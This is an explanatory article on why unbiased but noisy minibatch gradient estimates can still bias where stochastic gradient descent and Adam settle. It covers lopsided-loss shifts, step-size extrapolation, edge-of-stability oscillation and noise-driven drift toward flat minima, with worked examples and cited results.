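# How noisy but unbiased gradient estimates can mislead an optimiser

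## What an unbiased gradient estimate does and does not guarantee

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its numerical parameters, sometimes many billions of them, to reduce the loss, which is the average of how badly the model does on each example in a collection. The standard method is to compute the gradient, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, take a small step the opposite way, and repeat. Using every example for every step would take too much computation, so training programs estimate the gradient from a small random batch. The estimate is noisy but usually unbiased, meaning that its average over all the batches that could have been drawn equals the true gradient. Training on unbiased estimates can still end in the wrong place, because a later part of the procedure often treats errors in one direction differently from errors in the other.

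### Terms

Write θ for the parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient g lists how fast L changes as each parameter changes on its own. Curvature is how fast the gradient itself changes: the second derivative when there is one parameter, and a table of second derivatives, the Hessian matrix H, when there are many. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats the update

θ ← θ − ηĝ

where ĝ is a gradient estimate and η is the step size, also known as the learning rate. The estimate usually comes from a minibatch, a random set of B examples.

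McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, set out the basic statistics. If the B examples are independent draws, the average of ĝ over all possible minibatches is exactly g, and the covariance of ĝ is Σ/B, where Σ is the per-example noise covariance, a matrix that records how much the gradient varies from one example to the next. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the typical error. (Drawing without replacement from a dataset of D examples changes the factor 1/B to roughly 1/B − 1/D, which matters only when the batch is a sizeable share of the data.)

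Bias is the difference between an estimate's average and the true value, and variance measures how widely estimates scatter around that average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging many independent estimates reduces the variance but not the bias. Optimisation theory also uses "bias" in a different sense, where the "bias term" of a convergence bound is the remaining effect of a bad starting point.

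Reinforcement learning trains a system on the consequences of its own actions. A policy is a probability distribution over actions in a given situation, and a reward is a number that scores the result of an action. The aim is a policy with high expected reward. Since the system can try only some of the actions, it uses sampled actions to estimate how to change the policy's parameters to raise expected reward. This estimate is called a policy gradient. In its usual form, each sampled action contributes the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, multiplied by its advantage, which is how much better the action did than a baseline such as the average reward. If an older version of the policy produced the samples, each contribution is also multiplied by an importance weight, which is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The weights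 make the estimate correct on average, but they add variance when the two policies differ a good deal.

### Averaging and non-linear operations

Unbiased gradient estimates can mislead an optimiser mainly because averaging commutes only with linear operations. Doubling an unbiased estimate gives an unbiased estimate of twice the quantity. Subtracting it from θ gives, on average, the same new θ as subtracting the true gradient. But the average can differ from what the true gradient would give after a non-linear operation, such as squaring the estimate, taking a root, dividing by it, clipping it, keeping only its sign or picking the largest of several estimates.

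Jensen's inequality gives the direction of the error. For a function f whose graph bends upwards, the average of f(X) is at least f of the average of X; for a graph that bends downwards the inequality reverses. When the noise is small, the size of the gap is about ½f″(m)·Var(X), where m is the average of X. So the gap grows with the variance of the input and with the curvature of the function. Nayak, White and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Stochastic Update Bias in Preconditioned Language Model Optimizers*, give a two-point example. Let a quantity come out as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, so that it averages 1. Its inverse comes out as 2 or 2/3, which averages 4/3. (The approximation gives 1.25, which is close, considering how large the noise is.)

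The squared length of the gradient is the case that matters most in practice. Write ĝ = g + e, where the error e averages zero. Then

|ĝ|² = |g|² + 2g·e + |e|².

The middle term is linear in e and averages to zero. The last term is never negative and averages to the total variance of ĝ, so

E|ĝ|² = |g|² + tr(Σ)/B,

where E means the average over minibatches and tr(Σ), the trace, is the sum of the per-example variances of all the coordinates. At an exact minimum g is zero, yet the squared length of the estimate still averages tr(Σ)/B.

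When the batch size equals the simplified gradient noise scale, tr(Σ)/|g|², the squared length of the gradient estimate averages twice its true value. Aach, Wang and colleagues measured noise scales of up to about a million tokens (word fragments) in GPT-style language models (*OpenGNS*, 2026). At that noise scale, the squared length estimated from a batch of 131,072 tokens would average between eight and nine times its true value.

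Because the inflation follows a known law, measurements at two batch sizes are enough to remove it. The identity gives one equation for the small batch and one for the big batch, with the same two unknowns, and solving them gives

|g|² ≈ (B_big|ĝ_big|² − B_small|ĝ_small|²) / (B_big − B_small).

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) applied this method with batches of 1 and 64 to language models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. It averaged the estimates of tr(Σ) and |g|² over 4,096 batches each before taking their ratio to get the noise scale. Averaging 4,096 noisy ratios instead would have reintroduced bias, because a ratio is non-linear.

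Curvature turns the same algebra into a cost in loss. For a small step, McCandlish and colleagues expand the expected loss after an SGD update as

E[L(θ − ηĝ)] ≈ L(θ) − η|g|² + ½η²(gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B).

Noise in the gradient estimate does not affect the η term of the expected change in loss, because that term is linear in the estimate, but it does contribute to the η² term. At a minimum the true gradient is zero, so only the noise contribution remains. A step from there leaves the parameters unchanged on average but increases the expected loss.

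### Four places where bias can enter

Unbiasedness is a property of the gradient estimate alone, not of the update made from it, the place where training settles, or the result someone reports at the end.

The usual argument that minibatch gradients are unbiased requires the loss to be a plain average over examples. If examples interact through a shared quantity, for instance when the loss includes the logarithm of an average over the whole dataset, the minibatch gradient is generally biased. *A stochastic gradient algorithm for non-separable optimization with convergence guarantee* (2026) describes a bias that depends on the batch size and on how sensitive the loss is to the shared quantity.

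In plain SGD, the update is also unbiased, because it only multiplies ĝ by a constant. Most language-model training uses Adam or a relative, which divides each coordinate of a smoothed gradient by the square root of v, a running average of that coordinate's squared gradients. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies the squared-gradient identity to each coordinate, so v averages μ² + σ²/B, where μ is the true gradient in that coordinate, σ² is the per-example variance and B is the batch size. Suppose two coordinates have the same true gradient, 0.1. The first has no noise, so v settles at 0.01 and Adam moves by 0.1/0.1, or one full step size. In the second, the minibatch noise has a standard deviation of 1, so v settles near 1.01 and the average move is about a tenth of a step size. Both estimates are unbiased and both moves have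 the right sign on average, but the first move is about ten times as long as the second, whereas without noise they would be equal.

Nayak and colleagues measure bias against a different target, the update an optimiser would make if it knew the long-run average of its own denominator, and find two biases. One comes from inverting a noisy denominator, as in the two-point example. The other arises because the same minibatch enters both the numerator and the denominator, which correlates their errors. The algebra is not in doubt, but it is harder to say how much the biases harm training. Correcting for both lowered the held-out loss of a half-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, from 4.836 to 4.687, but the corrected run also used a 50% larger step size for most of its parameters. With the optimiser Sophia, the step size stayed the same and the loss fell by 0.070,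 but the corrected run used two groups of 512 examples per step instead of one. When the team fine-tuned an already trained model, the gains were 0.001 or less.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem. A policy gradient is linear in the advantages when clipping is inactive, so we can calculate how noisy rewards change the expected gradient. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that this calculation does not carry over to the parameters, because Adam's normalisation is non-linear, so a gradient that is smaller on average need not produce a proportionally smaller update.

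Where training settles is a separate matter again, even for plain SGD. Garrigos and Gower (2024), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove a typical guarantee. It assumes a smooth average of bowl-shaped losses with curvature at least μ everywhere (μ is now a curvature, not a gradient) and a small enough constant step size. The expected squared distance from the minimum after t steps is then at most

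(1 − ημ)ᵗ × (initial squared distance) + 2ηV/μ,

where V is the variance of a single-example gradient at the minimum. The starting point's influence dies away and the second term stays. The guarantee is therefore a neighbourhood, and nothing in it requires the parameters to be centred on the minimum within that neighbourhood. One exception is worth knowing. If a single setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every example at once, V is zero and SGD does converge with a constant step size.

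A biased update can change where the optimiser settles. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization under Persistent State-Dependent Bias*, study hardware that rescales each component of the intended update by an amount that depends on its current state. SGD on such hardware in effect minimises the loss plus a penalty, and the minimum of that sum is at a different point from the minimum of the loss alone. *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) draws a related distinction between errors in the gradient, in the objective and in the location of the minimum.

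Even when training is sound, the reported score can be misleading. If a team trains twenty models and publishes the best validation score, that score is partly luck, because taking a maximum is non-linear and does not preserve unbiasedness. This is the optimiser's curse, which is closely related to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises it.

### Why small biases matter

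A bias much smaller than the noise on any one step can still decide the outcome. Suppose each step has a fixed error b and an independent random error with standard deviation s. After T steps, the fixed errors add up to bT. The random errors partly cancel, and because their variances add up to Ts², their total has a typical size of s√T. The fixed total overtakes this after (s/b)² steps, which is 10,000 steps when b is 1% of s.

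| Steps | Accumulated bias (b = 0.01s) | Typical accumulated noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1s | 10s |
| 10,000 | 100s | 100s |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000s | 1,000s |

The same arithmetic makes the bias hard to notice. The average of 10,000 separate draws still has a random error as large as the bias.

These sums apply to a parameter that drifts freely. Near a minimum, curvature pulls the parameter back, so neither total grows without limit. On a parabola with curvature h, a constant bias b in the gradient estimate moves the resting point a distance b/h from the minimum, and noise scatters the parameter around that point with a standard deviation of about s√(η/(2h)). Reducing the step size η reduces the scatter but does not change the offset. The two are equal when ηh = 2(b/s)², which is 0.0002 when b is 1% of s, and at any smaller step size the bias is the larger error. *On the Convergence of SGD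 with Biased Gradients* (2020) finds that if the bias instead shrinks along with the gradient, SGD can reach the same accuracy as with unbiased estimates, provided the bias is no larger than the expected gradient.

In low-precision arithmetic, rounding numbers to the nearest value on a coarse grid can produce errors in the same direction step after step. Stochastic rounding instead picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with probabilities that make the average exact. This removes the bias but adds noise. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that stochastic rounding of the gradients was essential for a 12-billion-parameter model to converge in a 4-bit format. Using it in the forward pass, where the model computes its predictions, was harmful because it made the individual rounding errors larger. The square-root growth of accumulated error also depends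 on the errors being independent. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) notes that rounding operations which share random thresholds break this assumption.

An unbiased input also does not help when the next operation is non-linear enough. *MuonQ* (2026) tried stochastic rounding in a 4-bit version of Muon, an optimiser that keeps the direction of a matrix-shaped update and discards its magnitude. On a 124-million-parameter model, perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) was 42.99 with stochastic rounding and 40.93 with ordinary rounding. *MuonQ* suggests that random errors do not cancel over time once the optimiser has discarded the magnitudes. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is one small experiment.

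### Useful biases

A little bias is worth accepting when it cuts variance enough to lower the mean squared error. The noise in SGD can also lead training to a better solution than the minimum of the training loss. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained image classifiers with different batch sizes and found that smaller batches kept the largest curvature of the full loss lower. Many researchers credit such flatter regions with better performance on new data. Minibatch noise may therefore help a classifier on unseen images, even though it has misled the optimiser if the goal is the lowest possible training loss.

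Whether a gradient estimate is biased depends on which function's gradient it is meant to estimate. One way to optimise a function without computing its gradient is to perturb the parameters at random and estimate the gradient from how the value changes. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) points out that these estimates are unbiased for the gradient of a smoothed version of the function, in which each point takes the average value of its surroundings, but biased for the gradient of the function itself.

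## Constant step sizes on a lopsided loss

Plain SGD smooths its loss in much the same way, without added perturbations. With a constant step size, gradient noise keeps the parameters moving around a minimum indefinitely. The long-run distribution of their positions is called the stationary distribution, and the true gradient averages to zero over it. If the loss is a parabola, it follows that the average position is exactly the minimum. On a lopsided loss, whose curvature differs on the two sides of the minimum, the average position lies on the flatter side, at a distance from the minimum proportional to the step size.

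### Deriving the shift

Take a single parameter θ and a loss with its minimum at θ*. The update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(L′(θₜ) + eₜ),

where the errors eₜ are independent, average zero and have variance σ². Once the process has settled, θₜ and θₜ₊₁ have the same distribution and so the same average. Averaging both sides of the update therefore leaves

E[L′(θ)] = 0.

No approximation has entered so far. Now let d = θ − θ*, and write h for the second derivative of the loss at the minimum and c for the third. Near the minimum the gradient is about hd + ½cd². Its average is zero, so

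E[d] ≈ −c E[d²]/(2h).

The size of E[d²] comes from the update itself. To a first approximation d becomes (1 − ηh)d − ηe at each step. Squaring and averaging gives E[d²] = (1 − ηh)²E[d²] + η²σ², whose solution for a small step size is E[d²] ≈ ησ²/(2h). Substituting this into the previous line gives the shift:

E[θ] − θ* ≈ −ησ²c/(4h²).

If c is positive, the curvature increases to the right and the parameter's average position shifts to the left. Noise pushes the parameter equally hard in both directions, but the gradient brings it back more slowly from the flatter left side. The minimum θ* is still the resting point, because the average update there is zero.

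With many parameters, the shift depends on the loss's third derivatives and on M, the covariance matrix of the parameters in the stationary distribution. It is about −½H⁻¹∇tr(HM), where the gradient differentiates the Hessian H and holds M fixed. For small steps, M solves HM + MH = ηΣ/B, so doubling the batch size B or halving the step size η halves the shift.

Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, prove the general result. They assume that the loss has curvature above some positive number everywhere and five well-behaved derivatives, and that the gradient estimates are unbiased and independent from step to step. The noise may vary in size from place to place, but only its covariance at the minimum affects the shift to first order. For step sizes below 2 divided by the largest curvature, the process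 has a single stationary distribution and forgets its starting point exponentially fast. (The formula in their Theorem 4 lacks a factor of −½. Their Theorem 7, which they prove by a different route, agrees with the derivation above.)

### A worked example

Let L(x) = eˣ − x, which has its minimum at 0, where the second and third derivatives both equal 1. The gradient is eˣ − 1. Each gradient estimate adds noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so σ² = 1. The formula gives an average position of −η/4, which is −0.025 for a step size of 0.1 and −0.05 for 0.2.

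The direction of the shift does not depend on the approximation. At any step size for which the process settles, the average gradient is zero, so the average of eˣ is exactly 1 and, by Jensen's inequality, the average of x is below 0. Two more terms of the expansion give −η/4 − 7η²/48 − η³/16, which changes the numbers slightly.

| | Step size 0.1 | Step size 0.2 | Twice the first minus the second |
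|---|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | −0.025 | −0.050 | 0 |
| With two further terms | −0.0265 | −0.0563 | +0.0033 |

The shift is small compared with the scatter. At a step size of 0.1, individual positions have a standard deviation of about 0.22, roughly eight times the shift. The extra loss is about 0.027 on average for a single position, but only about 0.00035 at the centre of the distribution. Someone who stops training and keeps the last position will hardly notice the shift.

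The shift matters when the positions are averaged to remove the scatter, a standard method called Polyak–Ruppert averaging. In this example, the random error of an average over n steps is about 1/√n, which falls to the size of the shift after roughly 1,400 steps. After that, the shift is the larger error, and more steps only bring the average closer to −0.0265 instead of 0.

### Cancelling the shift with two step sizes

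Smaller steps reduce the shift, but they also slow training down. Because the shift is nearly proportional to the step size, there is a cheaper remedy, which numerical analysts call Richardson–Romberg extrapolation. Run SGD once with step size η and once with 2η, average the positions in each run, and compute

2 × (average at η) − (average at 2η).

The second run has twice the shift of the first, so the first-order terms cancel. In the worked example the remaining error is about 0.003, an eighth of the error at step size 0.1.

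Dieuleveut and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, on 10 million simulated observations in 4 and 12 dimensions. Without averaging, halving the step size halved the level at which the extra loss stopped falling. With averaging, that level was lower, and halving the step size cut it by a factor of about four. Both results match the derivation, in which the loss from scatter is proportional to E[d²], and so to η, while the loss from the shift is proportional to the square of the shift, and so to η².

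The extrapolated estimate levelled off much lower still. It also beat step sizes that shrink as 1/√k, where k is the step number, in the early part of the run, because constant steps forget a bad starting point faster. A combination of three runs,

(8/3) × (average at η) − 2 × (average at 2η) + (1/3) × (average at 4η),

cancels both the η and the η² terms, and its error did not level off at all during the experiment. One rival, an online version of Newton's method, also did very well, though it has no guarantee of convergence. These were simulated convex problems with at most a dozen parameters, so they confirm the theory without showing that extrapolation helps a neural network. A network's loss has many minima, and two runs with different step sizes can easily end near different ones, in which case combining their parameters makes little sense.

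If the two runs use independent data, extrapolation also makes the variance 2² + 1² = 5 times that of a single average. The remedy is to feed both runs the same random examples in the same order. The two averages then have the same leading random error, so taking twice one average minus the other leaves that error unchanged. Sheshukova, Belomestny and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson–Romberg Extrapolation*.

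They also bound the error after a finite number of steps n. The leading term shrinks as n^(−1/2), with the best possible constant, with or without extrapolation. Extrapolation improves the second term. For ordinary averaging, this term contains a piece proportional to η, from the shift, and another proportional to 1/(n√η). Balancing the two gives η = n^(−2/3) and a second term of order n^(−2/3). Extrapolation replaces the piece proportional to η with one proportional to η^(3/2). Balancing then gives a larger step size, η = n^(−1/2), and a second term of order n^(−3/4), which matches the best rate known for methods that use only gradients. Both step sizes depend on n, so n must be chosen in advance.

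For a million steps, and ignoring the constants, this lowers the second term from 0.0001 to about 0.00003. The leading term is 0.001, so the total error falls by only about 6%. The benefit is larger when someone fixes the step size for other reasons and then runs for a long time, because the shift stays the same while the leading term keeps shrinking.

The width of a confidence interval shrinks as 1/√n, so even a small shift of order η can leave the true minimum outside the interval unless η shrinks faster than the width. *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* (2026) shows that extrapolating from two runs on the same observations removes this first-order term. After that, η need only shrink faster than n^(−1/3), so that √n·η^(3/2) goes to zero. *Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026), which treats SGD as a nonlinear time series, uses three step sizes to cancel the η² term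 as well.

### Reshuffled data

The theory so far assumes a fresh random draw at every step, but most training programs shuffle the dataset, go through every example once, and shuffle again. Errors early in a pass partly cancel errors later in the same pass, which reduces the scatter. In the strongly convex case, the mean squared distance from the minimum falls from order η to order η². The shift on a lopsided loss also shrinks, because it is −c/(2h) times that mean squared distance.

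Reshuffling, however, adds its own bias. Once a pass has begun, the remaining examples are no longer a fair sample of the dataset, so the later gradient estimates are biased given the earlier ones. Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal (2026), in *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size*, find that the average position at the end of a pass is still off by an amount proportional to η. They propose extrapolating from two reshuffled runs, and state a theorem that the combination has a bias of order η³ and a mean squared error of order η². The theorem covers games between several players as well as ordinary losses. It requires a step size below 1/(3n) divided by the largest curvature of any single example, where n is now the number of examples, and the proof adds a little Gaussian noise to the updates.

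A case with two examples shows that the η³ rate does not hold in general. Their gradients are x + 1 and 2x − 1, so the average loss is a parabola with its minimum at 0. Averaged over the two possible orders, the long-run mean at the end of a pass is exactly η/(6 − 4η), or about η/6 + η²/9. Extrapolation cancels η/6 and leaves about −2η²/9, an error of order η², which is still a clear improvement on order η. The added Gaussian noise does not change this, because the updates are linear and the noise averages to zero. In experiments on two-player games with quadratic payoffs, Emmanouilidis and colleagues found that reshuffling and extrapolation together came closer to the solution than either did alone. But a quadratic has no third derivative, so these experiments test the bias from reshuffling and not the shift on a lopsided loss.

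### Oscillation without noise

The relation E[d] ≈ −cE[d²]/(2h) holds for any persistent movement around the minimum over which the gradient averages zero, even if the movement doesn't come from random errors. Gradient descent on the whole dataset, with no sampling noise, produces such movement when the step size is large.

On a parabola with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, and the parameter jumps from one side of the minimum to the other, landing farther away each time. On a lopsided loss the jumps can stop growing. Take L(x) = eˣ − x again, with no noise and a step size of 2.1, just above the threshold of 2. The parameter ends up alternating between about 0.315 and −0.463. The gradients at these two points cancel exactly, since the parameter returns to the same point every two steps. The midpoint is −0.074,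 on the flatter side of the minimum, compared with −0.078 from the relation above.

Neural networks spend much of their training in a similar state, called the edge of stability. Under full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, known as the sharpness, typically rises to 2/η and then hovers there, while the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction without diverging.

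Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain it with the same third-derivative term. Suppose that the parameters sit at a distance x from a centre θ̄, along the sharpest direction u. Then the gradient there is approximately

∇L(θ̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S,

where S is now the sharpness and ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest. Averaged over time, x is zero and the middle term disappears. The last term survives, because x² is never negative. If q is the average of x², the centre moves as if it were following the gradient ∇L + ½q∇S. (With one parameter, ∇S is simply the third derivative.) The oscillation thus acts as a penalty on sharpness. It also explains why the oscillation does not blow up. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the oscillation grows, the penalty grows with its square, and the sharpness falls back below the threshold.

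The size of the spread is where the two cases part. In SGD the noise sets it, at about ησ²/(2h). At the edge of stability q takes whatever value holds the sharpness at 2/η, namely

q = −2(∇S·∇L)/|∇S|².

When the loss has a weaker third derivative, the oscillations therefore have to grow wider before the penalty is strong enough. Inserting this q gives a smooth path for the centre of the oscillations, called the central flow. It follows the gradient of the loss but leaves out the part that would raise the sharpness above 2/η.

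The loss at the centre of the oscillation keeps falling, but more slowly than the gradient there would allow, and the optimiser cannot reach a minimum sharper than 2/η at that step size. The oscillation also adds about q/η to the measured training loss. Reducing the step size late in training, or averaging the parameters, removes much of this added loss, but neither undoes the effect on the path already taken.

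### How well the central flow tracks real networks

The derivation of the central flow is informal, so the evidence for it is experimental. Cohen and colleagues trained several kinds of network and compared the actual parameters with the predicted path. The parameters stayed close to that path, but they moved steadily away from gradient flow, the path of infinitely small steps, once training reached the edge of stability. In a vision transformer trained to classify images from part of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the theory also predicted the size of the oscillations along three directions at once. This is a demanding test because the individual oscillations look erratic.

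The predictions get worse at very large step sizes and after big spikes in the loss. On some problems, the flow gives the wrong size for the oscillations because it leaves out higher-order terms, and the error builds up over a long run. Both the spikes and the errors in oscillation size were more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, than with squared error.

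*The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) later derived the central flow as a formal limit of gradient descent in an idealised regime. Other models keep more detail. In *Edge Flow* (2026), the size of the oscillation has its own equation and lags behind the sharpness, so the model reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles. The central flow cannot reproduce this because it holds the sharpness at the threshold. On a convolutional network trained with squared error, both the central flow and *Edge Flow* matched the measured path, though the oscillations in *Edge Flow* differed somewhat from the real ones. *Rod Flow* (2026) instead models each pair of consecutive positions as the two ends of a moving rod.

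In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) show that the central flow is the rod flow averaged over a longer period. They compared the models on three small networks of 30,000 to 160,000 parameters, each trained on 5,000 images with squared error. For plain gradient descent, every model that accounts for the oscillation stayed more than ten times closer to the true path than gradient flow did. A corrected rod flow was the most accurate on two networks, by a factor of three to four, and the central flow was slightly more accurate on the third.

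The models' accuracy fell as more directions began to oscillate. The error rose about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the threshold and doubled with a third, though it remained more than ten times smaller than gradient flow's. The models also worked for Adam with its usual settings, where they were 20 to 30 times closer than the corresponding smooth approximation on two networks, but only about six times closer on the convolutional one.

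All these tests used the full dataset at every step. Regis and Chewi have no proof that either flow stays close to the true path, and they leave minibatch training to future work. In minibatch training, sampling noise and large-step oscillation both contribute to the spread.

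## Noise that varies from place to place

The derivations so far depended only on the noise near the minimum. But the size of the noise changes with the parameters, because the gradient varies more from example to example in some regions than in others. SGD therefore spends more time in regions with little gradient noise. This is informally described as a drift towards those regions, in addition to the movement downhill, but varying noise alone does not push the parameters in any direction on average.

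### The random-walk argument

The argument treats SGD as a random walk with a downhill tendency. Each step counts as time η. With one parameter, a step moves θ by −ηL′(θ) on average, with variance η²σ²(θ), where σ²(θ) is the variance of the minibatch gradient at θ. A continuous random walk matches this mean and variance if its average velocity is −L′(θ) and its diffusion coefficient (half the variance it gains per unit of time) is D(θ) = ½ησ²(θ).

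Now imagine many such walkers, with density p(θ, t). The Fokker–Planck equation describes how the density changes:

∂p/∂t = ∂/∂θ [L′p + ∂(Dp)/∂θ].

Expanding the inner derivative gives

∂p/∂t = ∂/∂θ [(L′ + D′)p + D ∂p/∂θ].

The last term spreads the walkers out. L′ moves them down the loss, and D′, which appears in the same place, looks like a second force that moves them towards less noise. With many parameters, this apparent force is −∇·D, where D = ηΣ/(2B), so it grows with the step size and shrinks with the batch size. *SGD Understood through Probability Current* makes the same prediction from a similar model, although its numerical solution became unstable on the loss it was meant to explain.

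### A walker in a box

A random walker moves in a box from −1 to 1 with reflecting walls and no loss gradient. The diffusion coefficient is 1 in the left half and 4 in the right half. The walker's average step is zero everywhere except near the walls.

In the stationary distribution there is no net flow, so Dp must be the same throughout the box. The density is therefore four times as high on the left as on the right, and the walker spends 80% of its time on the left because it leaves the quiet half more slowly than the noisy half.

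But nothing inside the box pushes the walker to the left. Without the walls, a walker that starts on the border between the halves is on the left with probability 2/3 at any later time. When it is on the right, it is on average twice as far from the border as when it is on the left, so its average position stays at the border. In the box, the long-run average position is −0.3 only because the walker reaches the right wall sooner than the left.

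On a parabolic loss with curvature h, the average position is still exactly the minimum, however the noise varies, but the most likely position is where L′ + D′ = 0, about |D′|/h towards the quieter side. Averaging the parameters over a long run will not reveal this shift.

### Why slow diffusion does not always attract

The argument faces a physical objection. Air molecules diffuse more slowly through the gaps in a large pile of rocks than through the open room around it, but at a uniform temperature the slower diffusion does not make the air in the gaps any denser.

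The two cases differ in what sets the size of a step. Suppose the space is divided into cells. SGD computes its gradient estimate before it moves, so, like the walker in the box, it leaves cell i at a rate rᵢ set by that cell and is equally likely to go left or right. The flows between neighbouring cells balance when rᵢpᵢ = rᵢ₊₁pᵢ₊₁, so cells with less noise hold more walkers. In the room, the passage between two cells sets the rate, which is the same in both directions, so the flows balance when the densities are equal. (Rocks block a molecule at the edge of the pile on one side, so it moves outwards on average, and this cancels the effect of slower diffusion.)

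It is easy to use the wrong version, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They derive their theory from the equation that suits the rocks, which has no D′ term. In their model, the flatter of two valleys also has less noise, so including the term would strengthen their conclusion that SGD tends to settle in the flatter one.

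### Noisy labels: a case with a proof

Varying noise can make the parameters drift on average when the loss has a valley of minima, as it often does in networks with more parameters than they need. Suppose a model with parameters a and b predicts the number ab, and the correct answer is 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum. The curvature across the valley is a² + b², so the valley is flattest where a = b.

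Now add random noise of +σ or −σ to the label at every step, and let e be the prediction minus the noisy label. SGD changes a to a − ηeb and b to b − ηea, so

a² − b² becomes (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²).

This is exact, and since e² cannot be negative, every small step brings a² and b² closer together, whatever the sign of the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and σ = 1, the difference between a² and b² halves about every 7,000 steps. Without label noise, training stops wherever it first reaches the curve.

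The average update is zero at every minimum on the curve. The parameters still move because the noise pushes them off the curve and the gradient returns them to a slightly different place. The informal argument gives the right answer here. Its apparent force −∇·D equals −½ησ²(a, b), which is the force from adding a penalty of ¼ησ²(a² + b²) to the loss.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves a general version for squared error with one output. SGD with fresh label noise approaches a stationary point of L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B and, for small step sizes, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian.

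The penalty comes from the spread of the parameters. When the model fits every training label, the Hessian H is the average of ∇f∇fᵀ over the examples, where f is the model's prediction. The label noise contributes a gradient covariance of σ²H/B. Directions with higher curvature receive more noise but also pull the parameters back harder, and these effects cancel to leave a variance of about λ/2 in every curved direction. That spread adds ½ · (λ/2) · tr(H) to the average loss, and the third-derivative shift described earlier moves the parameters along the valley in the direction that reduces this term. At larger step sizes, a direction with curvature h contributes −(σ²/2B) log(1 − ηh/2) to the penalty, which grows without limit as h approaches 2/η.

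The theorem has several conditions:

- The predictions and their first two derivatives change at a bounded rate.
- The step size stays a fixed margin below the stability limit.
- Zero training loss is possible, and near the minima the loss is not too flat compared with its gradient.
- Training starts close to a solution with almost no loss, and λ is small enough for the desired accuracy.

Under these conditions, SGD comes near an approximate stationary point of L/λ + R with high probability within a polynomial number of steps. The loss is divided by λ because otherwise the penalty would be so small that any minimum of L would count as an approximate stationary point. The theorem does not show that SGD stays there, or that it finds the flattest minimum.

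Damian and colleagues also tested the effect on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using the CIFAR-10 dataset. They began from two solutions that fitted the training data perfectly but scored only 76% and 48% on test images. Training with randomly flipped labels moved both to flatter solutions. The first reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second came within one percentage point of it. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at either solution, because the gradient of every example is zero there.

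The proof does not extend to minibatch noise in general. The covariance of this noise need not be proportional to the Hessian, and the effective penalty can change as the parameters move. Damian and colleagues construct an example in which minibatch SGD circles forever, which could not happen if it were descending a fixed penalised loss.

### Symmetries and balanced noise

Doubling a and halving b leaves the prediction of the model ab unchanged. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have a similar symmetry at every hidden unit. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps conserves a² − b², so its solution depends on the starting point, but SGD does not conserve this quantity.

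In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that this holds for a broad class of symmetries. Along each direction that leaves the loss unchanged, gradient noise drives the parameters towards a point where the noise from the two sides of the symmetry balances. This point is unique unless the noise balances everywhere along the direction, and it can lie at infinity. For example, if rescaling a whole layer does not change the output, noise keeps enlarging that layer's weights unless weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits their growth.

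In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) study networks of stacked linear layers with several outputs. They assume, following earlier small-step results, that SGD minimises the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the minibatch gradient. With one output and label noise, this gives the same penalty as the theorem above. With several outputs, the penalty selects the flattest minimum only if the label noise is equally strong and uncorrelated across them. Sharpness counts every output's sensitivity equally, but gradient noise weights each output by its label noise. SGD therefore reduces sensitivity in the outputs with more label noise while allowing it to increase in those with less.

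Their formula predicts that, for a very deep network that copies two inputs to two outputs, noise levels in the ratio 10 to 1 lead to a minimum about three times as sharp as the flattest one. In experiments with small nonlinear networks, including transformers, unequal label noise also led to sharper solutions. In the linear case, the sharpening stopped when the team switched to full-batch gradient descent. The theory covers small step sizes and describes where training ends, but not how long it takes to get there.

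### How accurate the random-walk model is

The continuous random walk only approximates SGD. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* that the average squared step is η²(σ² + L′²), while the usual model keeps only the σ² part. On a parabola with curvature h, this omission makes the predicted variance about 5% too low when ηh = 0.1. When ηh = 1, half the stability limit, the true variance is twice the predicted one. If the curvature also varies between minibatches, the model can predict that the spread settles when it actually grows without limit.

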